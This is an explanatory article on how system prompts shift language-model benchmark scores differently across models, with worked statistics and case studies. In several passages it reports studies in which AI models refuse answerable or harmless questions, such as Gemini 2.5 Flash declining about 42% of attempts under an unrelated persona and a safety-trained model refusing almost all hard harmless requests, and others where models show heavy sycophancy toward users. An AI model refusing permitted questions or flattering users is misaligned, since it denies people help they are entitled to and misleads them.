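# System prompts that help some language models and degrade others, and what this means for model comparisons

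## What a system prompt is and how multiple-choice tests are scored

A system prompt is text that a developer or provider places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. It may be a single sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or many pages of rules, and it applies to the whole conversation. The user usually does not see it. Researchers who compare models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) must also decide which system prompt to use, if any. This choice affects the scores, and a prompt that raises one model's score can lower another's. A ranking of models may therefore depend in part on a system prompt that readers of the ranking do not see.

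Several parties can write such instructions for the same conversation. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack in which the company that built the model sets rules that nobody below it can override, the application's developer adds instructions for that application, and the user may add lasting preferences, which rank lowest. These parties often cannot see everything the others wrote, since most companies that build large models keep their system prompts confidential. Although system prompts are widely used, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve.

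### The text that the model reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special markers) and computes the probability of each possible next token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a model trained for chat still only continues a sequence, so software must first join the separate messages into one text. The pattern for joining them is called a chat template.

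lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for a program that researchers use to run benchmarks, gives the example question "What is H2O?" with the options A. Hydrogen, B. Water, C. Oxygen and D. Salt. Suppose a tester puts it to one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In the format described in Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core concepts"), the model reads one continuous text. The system prompt comes first, then the question with its options. Each has an opening marker, the word "system" or "user", and a line break before it, and a closing marker after it. The text ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and whatever the model adds after that is its reply.

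The system prompt is text near the front of the same sequence as the rest of the conversation. It works as an instruction because developers trained the model on conversations in this layout, often with extra training to prioritize some instructions over others.

The markers themselves strongly affect performance. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral uses a pair of markers around each user message, while Zephyr uses a marker for each speaker, and either model would do drastically worse with the wrong set. Doubling a marker can also hurt performance. If the tester leaves out the final marker that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the harness, the tester has to turn on the chat template with an option. Template mistakes may therefore account for part of a system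 prompt's apparent effect, and a careful study rules them out first.

### Default, empty and missing system prompts

A model may receive a system prompt even when the tester doesn't write one. The chat template for the Qwen2.5 models (2024) inserts a default whenever the tester supplies no system prompt. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* quotes it: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Defaults of this kind help a model answer questions such as "Who are you?". Alibaba dropped the default with Qwen3 (2025), and the newer models can name their maker without it.

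DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. It advised users, including those running benchmarks, to avoid a system prompt and put every instruction in the user's message. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handled these differences by giving each model the setting its provider recommends. This is a sensible way to see each model in its usual state, but it means that "no added prompt" stands for two sentences of text in Qwen2.5 and no text in Qwen3, so a comparison "with and without a system prompt" has a different starting point in each.

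Recommendations about system prompts change quickly, even within one family of models. NVIDIA's model page for the May 2025 revision of DeepSeek-R1 lists support for a system prompt as a change from earlier versions. It also gives the prompt that DeepSeek uses in its own app, two short Chinese sentences with the assistant's name, its maker and the day's date. The format that DeepSeek documents for its later V4 models has a system role but no marker for it, so the system text runs from the marker that begins the whole sequence to the first user marker. If the tester asks for maximum reasoning effort, the software also inserts a paragraph before the system prompt, possibly without the tester's knowledge, with instructions to be very thorough and write out the entire deliberation.

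Some templates have no place for a system prompt. Google trained its downloadable Gemma models, up to Gemma 3, with only two roles, user and model, according to its *Gemma formatting and system instructions*. The document tells developers to put system-level instructions inside the first user message. A study that reports the effect of a "system prompt" on Gemma 3 has therefore measured the effect of a longer user message. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* shows that Gemma 4 has a system turn with its own marker, where developers can also place a special token to switch on the model's thinking mode.

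OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models have two roles, system and developer, where most templates have one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks the user's. The system message also sets how long the model reasons, with text such as "Reasoning: low". On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low setting and 92.5% at the high one, without tools. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the difference was smaller, 85.9% against 90.0%. OpenAI trained the model to respond to these words, so they work more like a switch than like ordinary advice. A tester who replaces the whole system prompt could therefore change the reasoning level without meaning to.

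### The app and the programming interface

In a consumer app, the company writes the model's system prompt. Developers who use the same model through a programming interface (API) write their own or leave it empty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies that publish their app prompts. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the prompt in the Claude apps supplies up-to-date information, such as the current date, and encourages certain habits, such as putting code in a standard format. Updates to this prompt do not apply to the API.

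The app prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic lists four dated prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5 between July and November 2024. For Claude Opus 5, it published one dated July 24, 2026, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains another dated November 9. The later prompt opens with information about Anthropic's products and mentions Claude Fable 5.2, a model newer than Opus 5. This information wouldn't help with an exam question, and an API test normally leaves it out.

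The published text may not be everything the model reads in the app. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a missing section. According to Claude's reply, the app adds notes on memory, rules for web search and citation, and instructions for creating files after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished. A model's description of its own input isn't proof, but an app that offers search and memory has to explain them to the model somewhere. Pasting the published prompt into an API call will therefore probably not reproduce the app exactly.

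A published score therefore measures a model with a particular system prompt, which is often not the one most users have. OpenAI reported its main gpt-oss results with the model's default system prompt. Developers who build products on gpt-oss usually add their own instructions, and the published results do not show how the model performs with them.

### Three ways to score an answer

Testers have three common ways to score a model's response to a multiple-choice question as right or wrong. The question about H2O, where the correct option is B, can illustrate all three.

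**Log-probability scoring** treats the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer, without reading a written reply. Let x be all the text before the reply, including the system prompt and the markers. For each of the four letters, the scorer looks up log P(c | x), the logarithm of the probability of option c given x, and picks the largest. If the options are longer than one token, it adds up the logarithms for the tokens in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "B" a probability of 0.20, "C" 0.05, "A" 0.03 and "D" 0.01, and gives 0.60 to the word "The". A written reply would most likely begin with "The", but the scorer compares only the four letters, so it picks "B" and marks the answer correct.

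Since x includes the system prompt, a new system prompt can change all of these probabilities, and the answer changes from "B" to "C" if "C" becomes more probable. Much smaller changes, such as adding or removing a space, can also affect the probabilities. The harness normally puts a space between "Answer:" and the option, but removes it when the tester applies a chat template so that the harness's spacing and the template's formatting do not interfere with each other.

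This method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. lm-evaluation-harness supports MMLU and similar tasks only on interfaces that continue plain text, not on those that accept a list of chat messages. The method also works poorly for reasoning models, because it normally takes the answer before the model has done any reasoning.

In **answer extraction**, the model writes a reply and a fixed rule finds the chosen option in it. A tester might tell the model to end with "Answer:" and a letter, then have a program search for that pattern. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss on MMMLU, a version of MMLU that professional translators put into 14 languages. Its program stripped formatting symbols from each reply and searched for the word for "Answer" in the language of the question. A rule like this finds the letter in "Answer: B" but finds nothing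 in "H2O is the chemical formula for water", so the model gets no credit for that correct statement.

**Judge scoring** gives a second language model the question, the correct answer and the written reply, and has it decide whether the reply matches the answer. The judge would very likely accept the sentence about water. This tolerance makes judges useful where no simple rule works, and several of the 36 instruction-following benchmarks that Dong and colleagues survey rely on them. FoFo, for instance, uses a judge to check whether a reply has the layout of a medical report or another specialist document. But the judge can be wrong. Dong and colleagues used a language model to check their own test questions, and warn that its judgments may introduce subtle biases or misclassifications. A judge also has its own prompt, whose wording can affect the verdicts.

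The same reply can therefore count as right under one scoring method and wrong under another. Two studies that give the same model the same system prompt may report different effects for this reason alone, so studies should state their scoring method with any result.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Even with the prompt and the scoring method fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If the model's chance of getting a random question right is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n independent questions is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

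standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 72% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. In roughly 95 of 100 such tests, the model's score would fall within 4 points of the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Tests of about this size are common. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, has 541 prompts. Halving the error requires four times as many questions.

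The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so it usually understates the uncertainty when several questions concern the same passage or fact. It also treats the system prompt as fixed, so a standard error of 2 points doesn't measure how much the score would change with a different prompt.

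## When the same system prompt raises one model's score and lowers another's

The **prompt effect** is a model's score with a system prompt minus its score on the same questions without that prompt. When the tester leaves the prompt out, the model may still use a default one, as Qwen2.5 does.

The **prompt-by-model interaction** is the difference between a prompt's effects on two models' scores. If a prompt adds 3 points to both scores, the interaction is zero and the gap between the models stays the same. If it adds 5 points to one and 1 point to the other, the interaction is 4 points, and the gap changes by 4 points even though both models improved. The interaction is also nonzero when a prompt raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Many studies instead report the prompt's average effect across all models, which gives no information about the interaction.

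### A worked example with two models

Suppose testers give models A and B the same 500 questions, with and without a certain system prompt:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Answers that became right | Answers that became wrong | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 350 right (70%) | 370 right (74%) | 45 | 25 | +4 points |
| Model B | 365 right (73%) | 355 right (71%) | 25 | 35 | −2 points |

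The prompt raises model A's score by 4 points and lowers model B's by 2, so the average effect is +1 point and the interaction is 4 − (−2) = 6 points. The prompt turns B's 3-point lead into a 3-point lead for A, but someone who saw only the average would think it makes almost no difference.

These effects could still be chance. Since each model answered the same questions twice, the uncertainty depends on the answers that changed. Let b be the number that became right, c the number that became wrong, and n the number of questions:

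prompt effect = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For model A, the standard error is √(70 − 0.8)/500, or about 1.7 points. For model B, it is √(60 − 0.2)/500, or about 1.5 points. If the testers ignored the pairing between A's two scores, they would get a standard error of 2.8 points and could mistake a real gain of 4 points for noise.

The 95% interval for A's effect runs from +0.7 to +7.3 points, and B's runs from −5.0 to +1.0. A's gain is therefore probably real, while B's loss could be chance. If the changes in the two models are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is √(1.7² + 1.5²), or about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval for that difference from +1.5 to +10.5. If the models tend to change on the same questions, it is better to subtract B's change from A's on each question and calculate the standard error from the spread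 of those differences. The prompt very probably changed the gap between the models, but it's unclear whether it harmed B. Showing that a prompt helps one model and harms another requires both effects to be distinguishable from zero.

The average effect of +1 point has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true average could easily be zero. A test with 50,000 questions would measure the average very precisely, but the average still wouldn't show that one model gained 4 points and the other lost 2.

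Opposite effects also often arise by chance. If a prompt has no real effect on either of two models, one model's measured score will still rise while the other's falls about half the time. With six such models, the chance that at least one score rises and at least one falls is about 97%. Neumann and colleagues found conflicting claims that personas improve performance, harm it or have no measurable effect. Real differences in how models respond could explain the conflict, but noise would produce the same pattern, so it is important to check the results for each model.

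### Code generation: a gain for a large model and a loss for a small one

The clearest case comes from programming. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested four models with five system prompts in Java and Python, with and without worked examples and under different sampling settings, for a total of 360 configurations. Three of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The fourth was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025). Each language had 230 problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

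Each of the five prompts adds a rule to the one before. The shortest tells the model that it is a highly skilled code generator and asks for an executable method. The next prompt adds a rule to follow the given function signature, and the third adds one to handle invalid inputs. The fourth, which Cheng and Mastropaolo call "reasoning-guided", also tells the model to think step by step before writing code and to keep this reasoning private. The last one adds edge cases. The baseline here is therefore a short system prompt, and the effects below are for replacing it with the reasoning-guided one. They come from Java problems without worked examples, with the model always choosing its most probable next token:

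| Model | Short prompt | Reasoning-guided prompt | Difference | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6% | 27.0% | −5.7 points | yes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6% | 36.1% | +3.5 points | no |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4% | 42.6% | +5.2 points | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.6% | 40.4% | +0.9 points | no |

The average change across the four models is +1 point, as in the worked example. But the smallest model lost almost 6 points and the largest gained about 5.

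Cheng and Mastropaolo used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that became right with the number that became wrong, and corrected for testing several prompts. Their reported odds ratios imply that the 1.5B model solved 7 problems it had failed before and failed 20 it had solved, while the 32B model gained 16 and lost 4. The standard errors of these changes in score are about 2.2 and 1.9 points. The two changes differ by 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 if they are unrelated. Both changes differ from zero, in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the prompt harmed the 1.5B model and helped the 32B model.

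A search through 360 configurations will find some striking pairs by luck, but related results show the same pattern here. The prompts just before and after the reasoning-guided one also lowered the 1.5B model's score significantly, to 27.4% and 26.5%, and both raised the 32B model's score, though not significantly. When the models sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one, the reasoning-guided prompt again lowered the 1.5B model's score significantly, from 28.3% to 20.9%, and the 32B model's score rose from 36.5% to 40.0%. These runs used the same 230 problems, so they do not show that the result would hold on others.

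The opposite effects disappeared when Cheng and Mastropaolo put three fixed worked examples in the user's message, and the reasoning-guided prompt raised the Java scores of all four models. With the short prompt, adding the examples had lowered the 32B model's score from 37.4% to 7.0%, and the reasoning-guided prompt raised it only to 22.6%. In Python, none of the prompt changes had a significant effect when the models always took the most probable token. A prompt's effect can therefore differ greatly between two models in one language and differ little or not at all between the same two models in another.

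### Persona prompts

Much of the other research concerns persona prompts, which assign the model a role, such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. A later version covers nine open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

The study's main analysis was a regression that gave each model its own baseline accuracy but estimated a single effect for each role across all the models. None of the 162 roles did significantly better than no role. Because each estimate is an average across models, a role that raised one model's accuracy by 3 points and lowered another's by 3 would get an estimate near zero.

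Zheng and colleagues also looked at the models one by one. Most roles had no significant effect on any of them, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" for Mistral-7B. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B were insensitive to all 162 roles. A role that lowers Llama's score but doesn't change Qwen's alters the gap between them, so a role's effect probably depended somewhat on the model. But no role significantly raised any model's accuracy.

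Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a lot, but with 162 attempts at each question, luck alone would produce much of that gain. When Zheng and colleagues tried to choose the role in advance, most of their methods did only slightly better than picking one at random.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested fewer personas but repeated each question 25 times under every prompt. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The personas included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old toddler. The paper lists only one system prompt, about "a very intelligent assistant", so the personas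 probably went into the user's message.

On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from all five expert personas. The engineering expert added 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8. None of the other five models gained significantly from any expert persona, not even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model from the same family, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. With 25 attempts at each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash's gains are unlikely to come from a baseline that was low by chance. Expert personas therefore probably helped this model and harmed some of the others, though the interval for the engineering expert is wide because there were only 300 questions.

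The results on GPQA Diamond are weaker. The young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (interval 2.9 to 16.4), while o4-mini did worse than its baseline with the young-child, layperson and toddler personas. It would be surprising if a child persona improved answers to PhD-level chemistry questions. The p-value for the gain was 0.005, but the study made dozens of comparisons. In 50 independent comparisons with no true effects, there is about a 22% chance of at least one p-value this small. Basil and colleagues call the gain a quirk of that model, which seems right.

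When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it also refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question (about 42%), typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. These refusals are little evidence of what the model knew. A persona can therefore change the gap between two models when only one of them refuses questions outside its role.

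*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often improved or maintained performance and only occasionally harmed it. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered performance, even in the largest models. Together with Basil's results, these findings suggest that the effect of an expert persona depends on the model and the task.

Even when a system prompt doesn't raise one model's score and lower another's, its effects can differ a lot between models. Dong and colleagues found that one persona, used as a system prompt, significantly lowered how reliably Qwen3-8B followed instructions but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports that two personality prompts each lowered the accuracy of all three small models tested on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With the more harmful prompt, the 3-billion-parameter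 Llama model fell from 82.3% to 76.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 91.4% to 90.0%. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same prompt left the Llama model almost unchanged, at 73.7% against 73.5%, while the Qwen model lost almost 4 points. These results don't establish that either model is more sensitive overall.

Researchers also can't safely apply measurements from one model to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how persona prompts change the behaviour, rather than the accuracy, of seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that persona effects can be predictable without carrying over to other models. For OLMo-3, where the evidence was most robust, predictions fitted to the model itself did significantly better than predictions that used settings from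 any of the other six pairs.

### Mixed signs in other tests

Large differences also appear in 2026 products, though here the instruction was in the user's message. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed eye-test charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat apps. They name the product families but not the exact versions. Most of the charts consisted of 61 copies of the letter E, each pointing left, right, up or down, and the model had to report each direction. Half of the prompts included a rule for working out the direction from the letter's shape.

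| Model | Effect of the rule, fast mode | Effect of the rule, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | +24.9 points | +3.8 points |
| GPT | +0.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Claude | −8.3 points | −9.4 points |
| Gemini | −7.6 points | −12.9 points |

The study covers 50,420 judgements of single letters, but the effective sample is much smaller. On charts where every E points the same way, the models nearly always gave all the letters the same label, right or wrong, so a chart is closer to one observation than to 61. The error counts imply that Claude read only about 56 charts in fast mode, across both prompts, so a few charts could account for a difference of 8 points. Grok's gain in fast mode is probably too large to be due to chance. The losses for Claude and Gemini are less certain, although chance is a less likely explanation because each model's score fell in both modes.

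A change of prompt can appear to help one model and hurt another when both differences are within the noise. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) is a benchmark in which people and models answer questions about cases as the story unfolds. Switching from a simple prompting scheme to one with a discussion raised GPT-4.1's score from 1.45 to 1.60 and lowered GPT-5's from 2.10 to 2.02. Both changes are smaller than 0.17, the level below which the benchmark's uncertainty analysis found that differences are unlikely to be meaningful. The two changes differ by 0.23, but this figure combines the noise of both, so its threshold should be about 0.24. So these results give no good reason to think that the scheme affects the two models differently.

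*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how assistants misuse stored memories about their users. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with full-scale system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and found no systematic effect of prompt choice on failure rates.

This is reassuring about the average, but it's weak evidence against an interaction between prompt and model because each category had only 50 cases. On the test of whether a model uses irrelevant memories in its answer, changing from the ChatGPT-style to the Claude-style prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate from 38% to 50% and lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's from 74% to 64%. That is six more failures for Claude and five fewer for Grok. Without pairing the answers to each case, each change is only slightly larger than its standard error. On sycophancy, meaning undue agreement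 with the user's beliefs, three of the five models failed in at least 96% of cases with every prompt, so there was little room to see any harm. When Pulipaka and colleagues instead wrote prompts specifically to prevent these failures, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most of the improvement. The other three models still had high rates of sycophancy.

A small student experiment compared a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with a version that had extra safety training, using combinations of three system prompts: a few sentences, a list of principles and a list of rules. Any of the prompts greatly increased the original model's refusals of harmful requests. The prompts had a much smaller effect on how often the safety-trained model refused harmless requests. It already refused 98% to 100% of the hardest ones. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, both models did best with the shortest prompt.

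This fits the idea that training changes how a model responds to a prompt, but the experiment can't show it. The two models were built on different base models, one from Qwen and one from Llama, and there were only three runs. The first model also often ran out of tokens before answering, which lowered its accuracy regardless of what it knew. The student ran no significance tests, so the experiment doesn't add a case where a prompt's opposite effects on two models clearly exceed chance.

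### Effects measured on a single model

Some of the most precise measurements cover only one model, so they cannot show whether a prompt affects models differently. In an early example, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the paper that introduced Mistral's first model, reports scores on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model grades conversations out of 10. The instruction-tuned model scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's own safety prompt and 6.38 with the one from Meta's Llama 2. These are means over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07, so the drops are much larger than the variation between runs.

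The paper has no matching scores for Llama 2, but it compares the two models on one question, how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). Both answered correctly without a system prompt. With system prompts, Mistral 7B still answered and Llama 2 Chat 13B refused. We would expect this pattern if a system prompt's effect depended on the model, but the example is a single hand-picked question.

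In a much larger and more recent study, Kassis (2026, *Scientific Agents*) tested a public collection of 503 system prompts on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt is a manual for one scientific or engineering profession, typically with about 2,500 words on methods, tools and common mistakes. Kassis compared the manual for the matching profession with "You are a helpful assistant" and three other controls: the manual's opening sentence, a general guide to scientific rigour and a manual for an unrelated profession. Kassis kept the user's message the same and scored the answers with fixed rules.

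Across nine sets of science questions (4,488 questions in total), the matching manual changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points relative to the short baseline. The 95% interval, −1.5 to +0.2, comes from recalculating the average on 10,000 random redraws of the questions. The manual for an unrelated profession did about as well as the matching one, differing by 0.3 points. Kassis works for K-Dense, the organisation that made the manuals, so bias in favour of the manuals is unlikely to have produced this result.

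There is little sign here that averaging over tasks hides opposite effects, as averaging over models can. The largest gain on any of the nine sets was 0.8 points, on SuperGPQA, with an interval from −0.6 to +2.1. The largest loss was 2.2 points, on a medical test, and its interval excludes zero under only one way of grouping the questions. When Kassis ran 280 of the SuperGPQA questions three times, the manual's effect was +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points, so a single run can easily be off by a point.

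The manuals did much worse on 60 bioinformatics problems that required the model to analyse data with software tools. Over three runs, the model solved 46.7% of the problems with the bioinformatician's manual and 56.7% with the short prompt, a difference of −10.0 points (interval −16.7 to −3.3). An attempt scored zero if it reached 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes before answering. The software sends the system prompt again on every turn, so a long manual uses up the token allowance faster. With the manual, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 of 180 without it.

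Among the attempts that finished in the first run, the model solved 87.9% with the manual and 87.8% with the short prompt. This suggests that the limits caused most of the loss, but the model may not have reasoned equally well with both prompts, since the manual also affected which attempts finished. The cloud machines may have kept files from earlier runs, so Kassis does not attribute the whole difference to the prompt. A model that needs fewer turns might lose much less from the same manual under the same limits.

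The provider's service failures had an even larger effect. On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, 27.9% of calls with the short prompt failed, compared with 1.2% of those with the manual. The other long prompts were about as reliable as the manual, so its scientific content was not the reason, and the cause is unclear. Kassis retried the failed calls for the main results, which show the manual raising the SuperGPQA score by 0.8 points. If failed calls count as wrong answers, the increase is 17.6 points. A tester who did not retry failed calls and compared Gemini with a model on a more reliable service could find a large prompt-by-model interaction caused entirely by those failures.

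## System prompts carried from one model generation to the next

A prompt that affects two models differently can cause problems when one replaces the other in a product. Developers often add a line to a system prompt to correct a tendency in the model they are using. When they switch to a newer model, they usually keep the line, even if the new model doesn't have that tendency.

Suppose a coding model reads two files before it edits a program, when it should read five. Its developer adds "Be thorough when gathering information" to the system prompt, and the model then reads five. The next model reads five by default, but with the old line in its prompt it reads eight, which wastes time and money. An outdated line may also have no effect, or it may make the new model use a worse method than it would without the line.

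Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls some system prompt lines "hot fixes". Breunig used a leaked copy to compare the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The older prompt discouraged bulleted lists without giving a reason, and Breunig thinks this partly explains why Fable 5 packed curt points into dense paragraphs. The newer prompt allows lists when they help. It also replaces fixed numbers of searches, such as three to five for a medium task, with an instruction to use as many as the answer needs. Across four versions of Claude Opus, from 4.6 to 5, instructions to avoid words such as "honestly" disappeared and later returned, apparently because training had fixed the habit only temporarily. These comparisons show what Anthropic changed, but not how much the changes affected the answers.

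To show that a prompt helps one model and harms its successor, a tester has to score both models with and without the prompt. Developers who report that an old prompt worked poorly with a new model rarely publish these scores.

### The Claude Code length limit of April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model calls tools to read files, run commands and edit code. In the weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic adjusted Claude Code to suit the new model, which tends to write more than Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, writing more makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. To reduce the length, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final response to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

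Anthropic tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. As part of that investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the change on April 20.

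The users' complaints are poor evidence about the length limit. Anthropic began investigating them in early March and traced them to two changes besides the limit. It had lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, and from March 26 a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic had dealt with both by April 10, before the length limit reached any users.

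The removal tests are better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, state the number of tasks or explain whether 3% means percentage points. In the earlier worked example with 500 questions, the standard error of a prompt effect was about 1.6 points, so a 3-point drop on a test of that size would be close to what chance can produce. Anthropic also tested several lines on several evaluations, which makes a chance result more likely. However, both models' scores fell, and the harm is plausible because a model may do some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, which a 25-word limit would cut short.

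The prompt lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, rather than helping one and harming the other. A comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 under this prompt would therefore have shown roughly the right gap but hidden the fact that both scores were too low. But a comparison of either model with a competitor's product would have been off by the full 3%.

Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received it too. Updating a prompt for a new model can therefore also make an older model perform worse. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also told its developers to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Any change that could make the model less intelligent will get a longer trial and a gradual release.

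### The shorter Claude Code prompt of July 2026

Three months later, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, reports the cut in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) and says it came "with no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations.

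The old prompt instructed the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Shihipar acknowledges that this was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need a longer explanation and some users want one. Anthropic used the rule anyway because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. The new prompt instructs the model to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

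Anthropic also found that a single request could contain contradictory instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. This happened because the system prompt, the user's message and other files each had their own rules. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but doing so took more careful reasoning.

This result is good evidence that much of the old text was redundant for the newer models, but it doesn't show that the text harmed them. If it had, the scores should have risen when Anthropic removed it, and Shihipar reports no rise. Shihipar also gives no scores for older models with the short prompt, so the claim that they needed the longer one is based on Anthropic's experience with them.

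"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations can detect. In April, several weeks of testing had missed the effect of a single line. Anthropic also moved some of the guidance instead of deleting it. Its instructions on code review and verification went into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and its advice about tools went into the tools' descriptions. The model therefore lost less guidance than the 80% figure suggests.

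### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has published advice on old prompts with several of its recent models. The most specific case comes from Cursor, a code editor whose developers tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) describes a block in Cursor's system prompt, named "maximize_context_understanding", that told the model to be thorough and get the full picture. Older models had needed this encouragement, but GPT-5 already gathered a lot of context by default. On small tasks, the block often led it to search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor removed "maximize_" from the block's name and softened the wording, after which GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

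OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a one-page sheet of tips, warns more generally that firm language written for other models can backfire. Neither document gives the number of searches before and after the change, or the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed. Unneeded searches waste time and money but don't necessarily make the final code worse.

OpenAI goes further in its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5, telling developers not to treat the model as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and to start with the smallest prompt that still works. Older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed help to stay on track. OpenAI warns that with GPT-5.5, such steps can add noise, narrow the model's search for solutions, or make its answers mechanical. Some lines are also no longer needed. Most system prompts can omit the current date, for example, because GPT-5.5 already has it in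 UTC.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised the scores of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeat the same tests. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, makes a less careful claim, telling readers that if their instructions still look like a GPT-5.5-era manual, they are "actively degrading" their results.

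OpenAI's figures don't support that for any particular prompt. They also don't show that the longer prompts had suited GPT-5.5, because OpenAI gives no scores for the older model. Leaner prompts might have helped GPT-5.5 just as much, in which case the long prompts were already hurting results before the change of model. Still, a gain of 10–15% is more than Anthropic reported from its own cuts, and it suggests that some of the removed text was harmful and not just redundant.

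The advice for the newest models shows how quickly a correction can go out of date. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describe default habits that differ from those of GPT-5.6, and from each other:

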